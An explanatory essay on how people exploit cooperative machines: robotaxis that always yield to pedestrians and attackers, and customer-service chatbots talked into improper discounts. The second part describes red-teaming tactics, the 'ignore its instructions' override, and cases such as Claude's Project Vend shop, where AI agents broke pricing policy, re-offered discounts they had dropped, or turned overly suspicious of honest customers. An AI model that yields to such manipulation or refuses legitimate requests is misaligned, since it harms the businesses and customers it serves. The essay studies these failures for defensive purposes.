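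A man in Denver trapped Waymo robotaxis and threw eggs at them, and Waymo had to take each car out of service for cleaning. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* puts the cost at about $2,000 so far, or less than $70 an attack, and says the district attorney's office had begun collecting evidence of possible damage. In early December, Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reported that officials were still deciding whether the man had committed a crime. At least one of the cars had a passenger, who told reporters that he was "more shocked than scared" and doubted that the man had noticed him.

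A passenger who wants an attacker charged may also need the company's help. Watson asked Waymo for its footage of the attack, but the company refused, saying he had given no proper legal justification. San Francisco police classed the attack as "malicious mischief", and Barmann writes that they couldn't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. If attackers know that the company may withhold the footage, the cameras that reassured Sorman-Nilsson deter them less than they appear to.

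Waymo says its support staff are available around the clock and work with the police, and it offered Green a free ride. In June 2025 it pulled its cars out of downtown Los Angeles after people vandalised several during protests over immigration raids, Fortune (2025) reports. Green suggested that the cars avoid parts of San Francisco where people often run into the street. Keeping cars out of an area protects passengers, but it also takes the service away from everyone there and gives opponents of robotaxis what they want.

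The rule about moving a car near people seems to have stayed the same from at least January to May 2026, since Watson met the same refusal Fulop had. In July, Barmann wrote that Waymo had done little about the danger to trapped passengers.

It is hard to say how often this happens, because the evidence is mostly news reports and passengers' videos. Waymo told KQED in 2024 that such incidents were "exceedingly rare" and pointed to its 100,000 rides a week, but it did not say how many incidents there had been. It can count incidents of this kind, as it did with the Denver attacks when it wanted someone charged. Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025. One trapped passenger per million trips would mean 15 cases that year, and one per 100,000 would mean 150. Waymo could call either rate rare, but the second would make a much stronger case for a leave-now button or a remote driver.

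## Making self-driving cars more assertive

The remedy that follows from the game of chicken is to give self-driving cars a credible threat, so that people are less sure the cars will yield. Human drivers pose such a threat without trying, but engineers would have to design it into a self-driving car.

An early trial suggested that self-driving cars might need to be more assertive. A driverless minibus ran for several weeks on a commuter route in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) reports that local people regularly pushed in front of the minibus once they learned that it stopped for any obstacle. Some pedestrians did this just for fun, which delayed passengers on their way to work. The paper gives no counts and attributes the finding to a study that was still unfinished.

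### Sequential Chicken

In ordinary chicken, each side decides once, but a pedestrian and a driver watch each other and can change speed until the last moment. Fox and colleagues designed Sequential Chicken in 2018 to represent this. Two players approach the same point at right angles, each along a line of boxes. On every turn, they simultaneously choose between SLOW, which moves them one box, and FAST, which moves them two. They can't steer, stop or signal, so each can judge the other only by position. Players lose time when they are delayed. If both enter the boxes around the crossing point, they crash, and the model measures that loss in seconds too.

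The solution works backwards from the end of the game. Suppose a turn lasts one second, so going SLOW once loses half a second, and a crash is as bad as losing three seconds. When both players are three boxes from the crossing point, they have one real decision left. If both go FAST, they crash. If both go SLOW, they end up two boxes away, where every possible next move leads to a crash. If only one goes SLOW, the other passes safely in front. The table gives the seconds lost by the player who picks the row.

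| | The other goes SLOW | The other goes FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SLOW | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| FAST | 0 | 3 |

The players are identical and can't agree who should go first, so the model has each of them choose at random. The odds must make the other player's two choices equally good, because otherwise that player would always pick the better one. If *p* is the chance that the other player goes SLOW, a player who goes FAST loses 3(1 − *p*) seconds on average, and one who goes SLOW loses 0.5 + 3*p*. These losses are equal when *p* is about 42%, and each player then loses an average of 1.75 seconds.

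That average is the value of reaching this position, and it goes into the table for the previous turn. Repeating the calculation gives a 37% chance of going SLOW at five boxes and 26% at seven, so players become more willing to yield as they get closer. With a more realistic crash penalty, the chance of going SLOW on the last turn is just under one half.

The contest continues until one player goes SLOW while the other goes FAST, which lets the faster player pass first. If each player went SLOW half the time, they would still be tied after ten turns in about one in 1,000 games. Starting further away makes a crash less likely, but never impossible. Fox and colleagues say that when position is the only signal, the best behaviour for both sides includes some chance of a collision. If the car removed that chance by always going SLOW, the pedestrian could go FAST every time.

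A car that can go first also helps when nobody is trying to exploit it. Camara and colleagues point out that two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two dominant ones, because they keep giving way to each other while getting closer. The family in the University of Copenhagen's example had this problem when they waved a car on and it stopped beside them.

### Replacing the collision with discomfort

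Camara and Fox call it unethical to program a car to hit someone occasionally so that others will make way. They also show that any unpleasant consequence can replace the collision in the model, provided that a milder one happens more often. They prefer a brief intrusion on the pedestrian's personal space. They use the zones from Edward Hall's 1966 book *The Hidden Dimension*, in which a person's intimate zone extends to 0.45 metres, the personal zone to 1.2 metres and the social zone to 3.6 metres.

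The threshold from the game of chicken, *T*/(*T* + *C*), determines how often the car has to hold its course. If a pedestrian loses one second by waiting and considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds, the car has to hold its course in about one encounter in a million. If she considers an intrusion as bad as losing three seconds, it has to do so in more than one encounter in four.

The milder threat therefore affects far more people. The invented fleet in the earlier examples meets 150,000 pedestrians a day. If all of them stepped out, the fleet would have to refuse to yield about once a week to maintain the threat of a collision, but about 37,500 times a day to maintain the threat of an intrusion. Both numbers would be lower if the threat worked, since fewer people would step out.

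People also may not always dislike an intrusion as much as losing three seconds. If they dislike a car coming close because it might hit them, the dislike should fade as they learn that it never does. If someone came to dislike an intrusion only as much as losing half a second, the car would have to hold its course two times in three. The discomfort might last if it is closer to an instinct.

Camara and Fox divide the space in front of the car into three zones, according to who can still prevent a crash. In the farthest zone, the pedestrian can get out of the way herself. In the nearest, neither she nor the car can prevent a crash. In the middle one, the trust zone, she can no longer get out of the way but the car can still stop. If the car drove close enough to put her in the trust zone and then stopped, it would make her uncomfortable without touching her.

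The faster a car is moving, the less time a pedestrian has to step out and force it to brake without being hit. Suppose the car is two metres wide and brakes hard after half a second, and the pedestrian walks at 1.5 metres per second. At 20 miles per hour, she can't get clear once the car is within about 12 metres, and it can't stop within about 10. The car travels from the first distance to the second in a fifth of a second, so that is how long she has to step out. At 5 miles per hour, the distances are 3 metres and 1.5 metres, and she has two-thirds of a second. Deliberate intrusions are therefore much more plausible with a delivery robot or a car creeping through a crowd than with a car at normal city speed.

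Some penalties don't require the car to hold its course. It could stop for the pedestrian and sound its horn every time. She would still save a few seconds by crossing, so the horn would deter her only if she found it at least as unpleasant as waiting. Camara and colleagues mention horns and jets of water as possible penalties. Hubei province in China has reportedly sprayed jaywalkers with water.

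### How much people fear the collision in an experiment

To choose the right frequency, an engineer needs to know how bad a collision or an intrusion seems to people. Camara and colleagues first tried to measure this with a board game. Sixteen people played Sequential Chicken in pairs, each revealing a card marked 1 or 2 every turn. They behaved as though saving time mattered more than avoiding a crash. They crashed more often when the winner got two chocolates, the loser got one, and neither got any after a crash. They were evidently playing to win, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave in traffic.

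Later experiments that Camara and Fox review produced very different values. Pairs of people who walked towards the same point in a laboratory considered a collision about as bad as losing three seconds. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, people gave up almost any amount of time to avoid being hit.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test with a real self-driving vehicle. It was a small research vehicle that carries one person, and for safety its firmware kept it below 0.2 metres per second (less than half a mile per hour). Soni and Fox slowed the pedestrians in proportion by having them take small steps and put a foot on every floor tile.

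Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of the vehicle. They knew that it would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to go first. Every half second, its software estimated whether the vehicle and the volunteer would meet. If so, it used the Sequential Chicken solution to choose between full speed and half speed. A researcher on board held down a switch and could stop the vehicle by letting go.

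Soni and Fox recorded 5,773 observations, and in 572 of them the pedestrian and the vehicle were in conflict. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these conflict states and the vehicle in 43%. To produce as many close contests as possible, the researcher started the vehicle closer on the next crossing if the pedestrian had won, and further away if the pedestrian had lost. This also pushes the result towards an even split, so the percentages don't measure who would normally win.

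Where people yielded is more informative. Almost none had yielded four metres from the crossing point, but if the vehicle hadn't yielded first, almost all had by the time they reached it. The model reproduced this pattern best with a crash cost of three seconds. It fitted less well within the last metre, where it predicted that people would yield about half the time, but they nearly always did. The vehicle's software had used a crash cost of 100 seconds.

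The researcher had to make three emergency stops. All the participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the researcher, and would have been less aggressive without the protection of the emergency switch. The experiment was about making a threat credible, but these participants had found that the researcher was certain to yield.

The experiment can show that software can play the game with a person in real time and that people give way to a slow vehicle roughly as the model predicts, but its speeds are too low to show how people value a real collision. A car at 20 miles per hour travels about 45 times as fast as the experiment's vehicle and carries about 2,000 times as much energy per kilogram. The three seconds may reflect discomfort at being close to the vehicle, confidence in the researcher with the switch, or impatience to finish the 20 crossings. Soni and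 Fox expected people to value a real collision at something like millions of seconds.

The study also didn't compare this vehicle with one that always yielded, so we can't tell how much time the threat saved the vehicle, or whether people would have pushed in more without the threat. A follow-up could have the same people face both policies in random order without telling them which was which. It would also need to run for weeks, because each person spent less than an hour crossing in front of the vehicle, which is too short to tell whether the discomfort wears off.

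### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo had meanwhile changed how its cars drove in ordinary traffic. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting their behaviour, saw them anticipating more and driving more assertively in general. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, confirmed the change.

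By December, residents had more examples for Bindley. Two Waymos zigzagged between lanes together through a tunnel. At a four-way stop with several lanes, another accelerated alongside the car next to it instead of waiting for its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, had just passed the front of a Waymo in a crosswalk when the car began to accelerate. One resident repeated a friend's story of a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without fully stopping, although the company says it designs its cars to stop.

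These are individual sightings, and some may be software mistakes. But Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service on San Francisco's busy streets, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, when a delivery truck blocks a lane, the law forbids drivers to cross a double yellow line but also to obstruct traffic. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around the truck, as a person would. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* gives another of the company's reasons, that assertive cars blend in and are more predictable.

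None of these statements gives exploitation as a reason, though Bindley herself compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of.

The change could still reduce exploitation. In an interview in KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete*, Bindley said that a Waymo used to always let the other driver go first when they reached a four-way stop together. A car that always yields waits just as long for a driver who is taking advantage of it as for one who simply accepts the offer. Now, she said, a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to go first, so a queue-jumper such as Riley Rojas can rely less on it yielding.

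Waymo's change falls far short of the credible threat in Sequential Chicken. In most of the examples, the car took its own turn or moved into space that someone had just left. It did not keep driving at a person in its way in any of them. People attacked Doug Fulop's and Sherman Watson's Waymos after the change, in January and May 2026, and both cars stayed where they were while people stood around them. Waymo seems to have removed some unnecessary yielding at junctions while still having its cars stop for people in their way, the response pedestrians and attackers rely on.

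More assertive driving can also break the law. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn despite a sign forbidding it and pulled it over. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker and promised to look into it. The officers couldn't write a ticket, because California law at the time provided no way to cite a car without a driver. Bindley's account doesn't show whether the U-turn came from the new style or was an ordinary error.

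That gap in the law has since narrowed. From July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 lets California police give the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when one of its driverless cars appears to break a traffic rule. This makes rule-bending riskier for a company than for a single driver. If a software update makes thousands of cars roll through stop signs, regulators may soon see a pattern in the notices that they can trace to one decision.

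### Crashes and pushing in after the change

The reporting on Waymo's new style describes what the cars do. It doesn't include how often people pushed in front of them before or after the change, so it can't show whether other road users now do this less.

To measure how people adapt to more assertive cars, Waymo would have to introduce the new software in some cities several months before others and compare how often people step out or cut in front of its cars. The usual test, installing the software in half the cars and comparing them with the rest, would show whether the new version loses less time in each encounter. It would not measure most of the adaptation, because people can't tell which version an approaching car is running and respond to the reputation of the whole fleet.

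The data on crashes are better, but they stop too early. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, covers 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicate reports and events that weren't real crashes on public roads, then kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places.

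| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (relatively small sample) |

The figures cover the polite Waymos, so they can't show whether assertive ones crash more. They provide a baseline, but with only 64 crashes, chance alone could make the measured rate about a quarter too high or too low. Even with unlimited data from 2025 onwards, a 20% rise in crashes would be hard to distinguish from chance, though a 50% rise should be clear.

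The baseline also involves judgement, since the researchers had to decide which crashes people would have reported. IIHS adds that companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive. Waymo does so voluntarily, but its competitors don't publish the same figures, so outsiders can't compare the companies' crash rates.

Waymo told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, over 100 million driverless miles. This is the company's own figure, and it combines miles from before and after the change, so it is of little use for judging how the change affected safety. Single incidents are even less useful. A Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, but a more hesitant car might have hit it too.

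### Whether a machine may threaten people

Before Waymo's change, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales asked the public whether engineers should ever be allowed to program a car to "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who doesn't move faces some chance of injury. Of the 125 responses covered in their 2019 analysis, about 60 were strongly against and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. People chose to respond, so these counts don't measure public opinion, but the arguments are useful.

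Disability groups and others objected that some people can't respond to a threat. A blind person may not see the car coming, a deaf person may not hear it, and a wheelchair user may be unable to move away quickly. A threat can't deter people who don't perceive it, but it endangers them as much as anyone else. Mild intrusions have the same problem, because the car has to identify who can get out of the way, and a mistake could injure someone who wasn't exploiting it.

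Other respondents objected to the order of priority. John Parkin, a professor, wrote that edging through would imply that cars had equal or greater rights than people. Sustrans, a charity that promotes walking and cycling, saw it as continuing decades of transport policy built around cars. PACTS, the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, holds that automated vehicles must make vulnerable road users feel safe, for instance by not passing close to them. That principle rules out the intrusions that Camara and Fox propose, even if nobody is hurt.

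Deliberately programming a small chance of collision into a car creates a further legal difficulty. Camara and Fox acknowledge that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated, which could make it murder, whereas a driver who hits someone through carelessness has usually not planned it. They consider the legal status of penalties milder than a collision unclear, and find almost no precedent for engineers deliberately harming members of the public, even to benefit a larger number of people.

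Fox, who helped develop Sequential Chicken, gave the strongest defence. He told the commissions that any vehicle, with or without a human driver, must be able to carry out a credible threat "in order to make any progress at all". It would do so extremely rarely, as in nuclear deterrence. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since Waymo already runs a large service with cars that reliably stop for people. It is more plausible for a future in which most cars are self-driving.

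Several companies replied more modestly that pedestrians already accept some risk when they step in front of a car. FiveAI, which was developing self-driving software, and the law firm Mills & Reeve stressed that edging through would happen at low speed. This addresses the objection that automated cars would introduce an entirely new danger, but not the objection about intention, because accepting the risk of a driver's mistake is different from accepting a company's decision to frighten pedestrians.

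Some respondents tried to define when edging forward would be acceptable. Apollo Vehicle Safety accepted moving forward to encourage people to give way, but thought that deliberate contact would probably never be acceptable. The Freight Transport Association would allow a car to edge through people who are walking, since they can move past it, but not people who are standing still. This rule would protect someone who has collapsed or is confused, but it would also let anyone stop the car by standing still, as the men who trapped Amina Green in her Waymo did.

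The easiest line to defend seems to be between taking one's turn and creating fear. A car that sets off when it has the right of way and the road ahead is clear threatens no one, and removes an advantage that other drivers had no claim to. Much of what Ludwick describes is like this, though setting off just behind a pedestrian's back is close to the line. A car that approaches someone to make them uncomfortable crosses it. A society might still allow that in some places, but the people it would frighten should have a say in the decision.

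The law could also punish people who obstruct automated vehicles, so that the cars themselves can remain harmless. Transport Systems Catapult, the taxi company Addison Lee and the law firm Kennedys suggested such penalties, with the cars' own recordings as evidence in some versions. Sustrans opposed any new restriction on where people may cross. A group of local authority officers pointed out that most country roads have no pavement, so walkers have to use the carriageway. A narrow offence of deliberate obstruction would avoid much of this difficulty, but prosecutors would have to prove intent.

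If the law allows some assertiveness, manufacturers will have a reason to add more. Fox told the commissions about informal talks with a car maker, known for its assertive and masculine brand, that had shown some interest in making its cars negotiate in a way that matched the brand. Buyers might pay for a car that gets them to work sooner by making other people wait, and rival manufacturers would then have to match it. Camara and Fox see a similar arms race in heavy cars, whose owners gain priority on the road until everyone else buys one too. Transport Systems Catapult warned that manufacturers might compete by having their cars cut in more aggressively. Many respondents wanted the government to set the ethical rules instead of leaving them to companies.

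## Talking a chatbot into a discount

A pedestrian who wrongly expects a self-driving car to stop may be badly hurt, but a customer who asks a chatbot for an undeserved discount and is refused loses only a few minutes and can usually ask again in a new chat.

### Why a chatbot gives in

The language models behind newer chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer agreeable replies. Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop and described the results in *Project Vend* (2025). The company suspects that training Claude to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems, because Claude made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

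When Anthropic's staff tried to order sensitive items or asked how to make harmful substances, Claude refused, but it gave the same people discounts. A discount does no obvious harm, so a model trained to avoid harm may grant one unless the business gives it a reason not to.

A business can write rules against discounts, but the model receives both the rules and the customer's messages as text. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) argue that models tend to treat the two as equally important. The IBM team told models that the policy outranked anything a customer wrote, but this did not reliably stop the models from breaking it.

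Chatbots also can't check much of what customers tell them. A chatbot may be able to look up an order, but it can't tell whether a lamp arrived broken or whether an employee promised a discount over the phone. Even where a record exists, the chatbot may not check it. Nakash and colleagues describe a traveller who wants to cancel a ticket that doesn't allow it and falsely claims to have bought insurance, hoping the airline's chatbot will accept the claim without checking.

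Finally, many chatbots start each conversation with no record of the last one. An employee would recognise a customer who came back five minutes after being refused a discount, but such a chatbot treats the second request as if it were the first.

### The arithmetic of trying again

If a chatbot grants an improper discount in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a customer who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one.

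If each attempt takes five minutes and one in 20 succeeds, a customer needs 100 minutes on average to get one discount. A £50 discount is then worth £30 per hour spent, and a £5 discount is worth £3 per hour.

A chatbot that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again, so repeating a request helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. In the IBM test, a simulated customer made 20 improper requests to an airline agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and tried each request four times. Single attempts succeeded 70% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, 99% of the requests would have succeeded at least once in four tries, but only 17 of the 20 (85%) did.

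In the extreme case, a chatbot might always grant one in 20 kinds of request and never grant the others. Its average would still be 5%, but repeating a failed request would never work. The 64% figure is therefore best read as a customer's chance of success if luck alone decided each attempt.

Customers can also learn from each other. George McGowan, a software engineer who haggled with the Nibble chatbot over a mattress, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he expected people to start sharing guides to getting the best price. Once someone finds a request that works, others can reuse it instead of spending 100 minutes looking for it.

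### A one-dollar car and an 80% discount

In December 2023, the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, agreed to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar to Chris Bakke, a technology executive. The chatbot called this "a legally binding offer", but Gizmodo's *I'd Buy That for a Dollar* explains that Bakke had goaded it into using those exact words. He posted screenshots as a joke, and Gizmodo does not report a sale at that price.

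Other people got the same chatbot to write computer code and discuss films. Fullpath, the company that supplied it, said these pranks were not normal shopper behaviour and that its chatbots helped tens of thousands of shoppers a day. It had also just released an update to identify and ban pranksters. Bakke gained attention but did not get a car. The case shows how easily people could steer an early chatbot.

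In 2026, a small British shop's chatbot offered a customer 25% off, and he talked it up to 80%. The owner had installed the chatbot to answer questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., when he was away. dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* opens by saying that the customer obtained £8,000 worth of goods, but the owner had cancelled the order.

The only source for this case is the owner's post on a legal advice forum, where he had a reason to present himself as the injured party. His description of the chatbot is still plausible, because the experiment at Anthropic produced similar behaviour under closer observation.

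### Claude runs a shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system.

Staff talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes, and it let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, from a bag of crisps to a cube of tungsten, an expensive metal. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

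The shop lost money partly because of haggling and partly because Claudius made ordinary business mistakes that nobody had tricked it into. It priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't researched them, and it passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online.

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the original model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, which usually led to higher prices and longer waits. The company counts this requirement among its most effective changes.

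Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which cost the shop the full price of a sale. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic says the two shared many blind spots.

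By the end of the second phase, the shop rarely had a loss-making week. Better instructions had reduced the unwise discounts, but the staff had also grown tired of asking for them, so it is unclear from the figures how much each change helped. Some staff had moved on to other tricks. One claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the manager, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee had become the shop's chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

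Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shopkeeper in their newsroom. They talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The reporters were trying to break the shop, as Anthropic's staff often were, so Project Vend is good evidence of what people can get from such an agent, but not of how often ordinary shoppers would try.

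A public shop would be a better test of that. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the project led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. One is Andon Market in San Francisco, where Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and two human employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

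### The haggling bot that held its price

The bargaining chatbot Nibble seems to have done better in 2024. McGowan first told it to ignore its instructions and sell him a £940 mattress for £500. It refused and made a counter-offer, and he eventually paid £870. Other people then tried to trick it, but Jamie Ettedgui, one of Nibble's founders, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that none succeeded.

Ettedgui has an obvious interest in saying so, but the reported prices support his claim. Another shopper, Akshat Giri, haggled hard and got no lower than £862, only £8 below McGowan's price. Giri guessed that the seller sets the price limits in separate software and the language model only handles the conversation. If he was right, a persuasive customer could change what the chatbot wrote but not the lowest price it could accept.

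A fixed limit doesn't stop people from exploiting the chatbot. If everyone learns to haggle down to £862, the seller gives up £78 on each mattress, about 8% of the price. But the seller can decide in advance whether it can afford that, which the owner of the British shop couldn't do.

### How recent models do against manipulative customers

Researchers have begun to test customer-service agents with simulated customers who want something the rules forbid. Some of these customers base their request on a false claim or leave out a fact that would disqualify them. Others claim urgency or say that another employee has already approved the request, and many simply keep asking. More technical customers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts or tell the model to ignore its instructions.

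*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as assistants in a simulated shop with 33 tools, a customer database and a written policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, played the customer. It couldn't see the policy and had a plausible story and a series of tactics to try when the assistant refused. The team wrote 17 kinds of improper request and made nine versions of each with different names and orders, for a total of 153 conversations per model.

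The table shows how often three of the assistants failed. The "simple" customer had the same goal and facts as the "persistent" one but no planned tactics. In the last row, a persistent customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple customer | 12% | 20% | 22% |
| Persistent customer | 28% | 34% | 36% |
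| Persistent customer after a legitimate request | 42% | 51% | 51% |

These rates overstate how often the customer won. If the policy allowed some other request, the customer made it after running out of tactics, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues also counted it as a failure if the assistant resisted the manipulation but then didn't complete that request. The rates therefore include assistants that became too suspicious to help as well as those that gave money away.

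The differences between these three models are too small to rank them reliably. With a persistent customer, each model's margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and more if we account for there being only 17 kinds of request. The other three models, which anyone can download, failed between 42% and 48% of the time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have newer models than those in the table, which may do better.

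The legitimate request may have raised the failure rate by building trust. Conversation length alone doesn't seem to explain the rise, because spreading the same improper request over more messages didn't increase failures in the two models the team tried this on. Sending the policy again before the improper request made no difference.

Failure rates depended heavily on the kind of request. All three models in the table failed every time a persistent customer asked for a refund without returning the item. But requests for a price-adjustment credit, the kind closest to a discount, were among the three kinds that almost never caused a failure. Current models may therefore be good at refusing plain requests for money off when a written rule forbids granting them, but a shop without such a rule has less protection.

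Earlier tests used other methods, so we can't use their rates to tell whether models have improved. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, sent 100 scripted messages to five models playing customer-service agents in ten settings, from airlines to second-hand marketplaces. Two language models scored the replies. After adjusting for the setting and the scorer, Zhang estimated success rates of 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% against GPT-5, 14% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% against GPT-4o and 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so newer models aren't always harder to manipulate.

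Zhang's agents had no tools, so the test measured only what they promised and not what they would actually pay. It also scored only the first reply, so it couldn't capture an hour of persuasion like the one in Britain. The messages worked about 56% of the time on airline agents but about 2% of the time in the second-hand marketplace.

Nakash and colleagues let their simulated customer study the airline's policy. With this knowledge and a plan, the customer succeeded against GPT-4o in 70% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for a customer who had neither. Appeals to emotion worked half the time. The same agent was much harder to fool in a simulated shop, where the customer got it to act without an identity check in only 2.5% of attempts.

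None of these tests involved real customers, so they measure how exploitable the agents are, not how many people exploit them.

### Who pays for the discount

The business pays first, and a small one may struggle to absorb the loss. If the British order was worth £8,000 at full price, honouring the discount would have cost the shop £6,400. At a 10% profit margin, the shop would need £64,000 of other sales to make that back.

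The company that supplied the chatbot usually loses much less. Fullpath attached a disclaimer to every chat, telling shoppers to verify information with the dealer. Nibble takes 2% of each sale, so the £70 that McGowan saved cost Nibble £1.40 and the mattress company £68.60. A supplier paid by commission also earns nothing if the customer walks away, so it has some reason to prefer generous discount limits.

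Zhang notes that a few people who obtain unauthorised concessions can shift costs onto everyone else. A large business can recover its losses by raising prices. If one order in 200 got 80% off, for example, the business would lose 0.4% of its revenue, and customers who hadn't pushed for a discount would pay slightly more to cover it.

### Good faith and obvious mistakes

A business could avoid these losses if it never had to honour what its chatbot said, but honest customers would then pay for the chatbot's errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case of the bereaved passenger, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

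Hinojosa argues that courts should handle such cases through apparent authority. An employee has apparent authority when the employer's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe that the employee has permission to act, even if he doesn't. A chatbot that carries the company's branding and answers on its official website could have apparent authority in the same way. Moffatt won on a different ground, negligent misrepresentation, because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its information was accurate.

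Under either approach, much depends on whether it was reasonable for the customer to rely on the chatbot. Moffatt asked about a kind of fare that airlines do offer, got a believable answer and followed it. The British customer spent an hour getting the chatbot to raise a discount that nobody had advertised. He also went ahead after the checkout rejected his code, a clear sign that the shop hadn't approved the discount. Hinojosa also considers the British case more straightforward because of how the customer behaved.

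Under the rule on obvious mistakes, English courts also generally won't let a buyer enforce a price that he knew the seller had offered by mistake. The rule clearly covers a one-dollar car, and it probably covers 80% off an order worth thousands of pounds. The customer could reply that there was no mistake, because the chatbot offered exactly the discount it meant to. But the owner never intended to sell at that price, and the customer had good reason to know it.

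Smaller discounts are harder to judge. If a chatbot offers 10% off to a customer who asks once, the customer has little reason to suspect an error, and the shop should probably honour the discount. As more sellers use chatbots that can bargain, such as Nibble, customers will also have more reason to believe that a chatbot is allowed to lower the price. Hinojosa opposes letting businesses avoid responsibility through a standard disclaimer, because customers would then bear the risk of a tool they didn't choose and can't check.

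### What the remedies cost honest customers

*Limits outside the model* are the most direct remedy. The language model can still write anything, but ordinary software rejects any discount above a fixed amount. The British shop had such a limit by accident, because its checkout accepted only real codes. Limits also make repeated attempts less worthwhile. In the earlier example, cutting the largest possible discount from £50 to £5 reduced the reward from £30 an hour to £3, although the chatbot granted discounts just as often.

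Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested fixed checks that compared each action the assistant proposed with the shop's policy and records. They also tested a second language model that read the whole conversation before approving an action. The table gives the averages for all six assistants.

| | No checks | Fixed checks | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with a persistent customer | 39% | 31% | 30% |
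| Honest requests completed | 93% | 96% | 86% |

The two methods reduced failures by about the same amount, but the second model blocked at least one action in 16% to 41% of conversations with honest customers, depending on the assistant. Some of those actions did break the rules. The fixed checks blocked nothing in honest conversations with the three assistants in the earlier table, and they prevented some mistakes by the weaker ones.

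Fixed checks still didn't prevent most of the failures, partly because they can't verify a story that appears only in the conversation. They also don't allow exceptions. A customer whose wedding order arrived late may deserve more than the limit, but the chatbot has to refuse or find an employee.

*Human approval* allows such exceptions but makes people wait. At the British shop, a customer who wrote at 6 p.m. would wait 15 hours for the owner's decision. Approval also takes staff time. If an employee needs two minutes for each request, reviewing 300 requests a day would take ten hours, while reviewing only the 30 largest would take one hour.

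Customers may also gain by pushing when a chatbot can refer them to a manager. In a pilot with one model, described in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated customers, the customer's behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy allowed refused cases to go to a manager. If insistent customers reach the manager more often than polite ones with equally good claims, the polite ones lose out. A business can reduce this problem by referring cases to staff based on the amount of money involved, regardless of the customer's tone.

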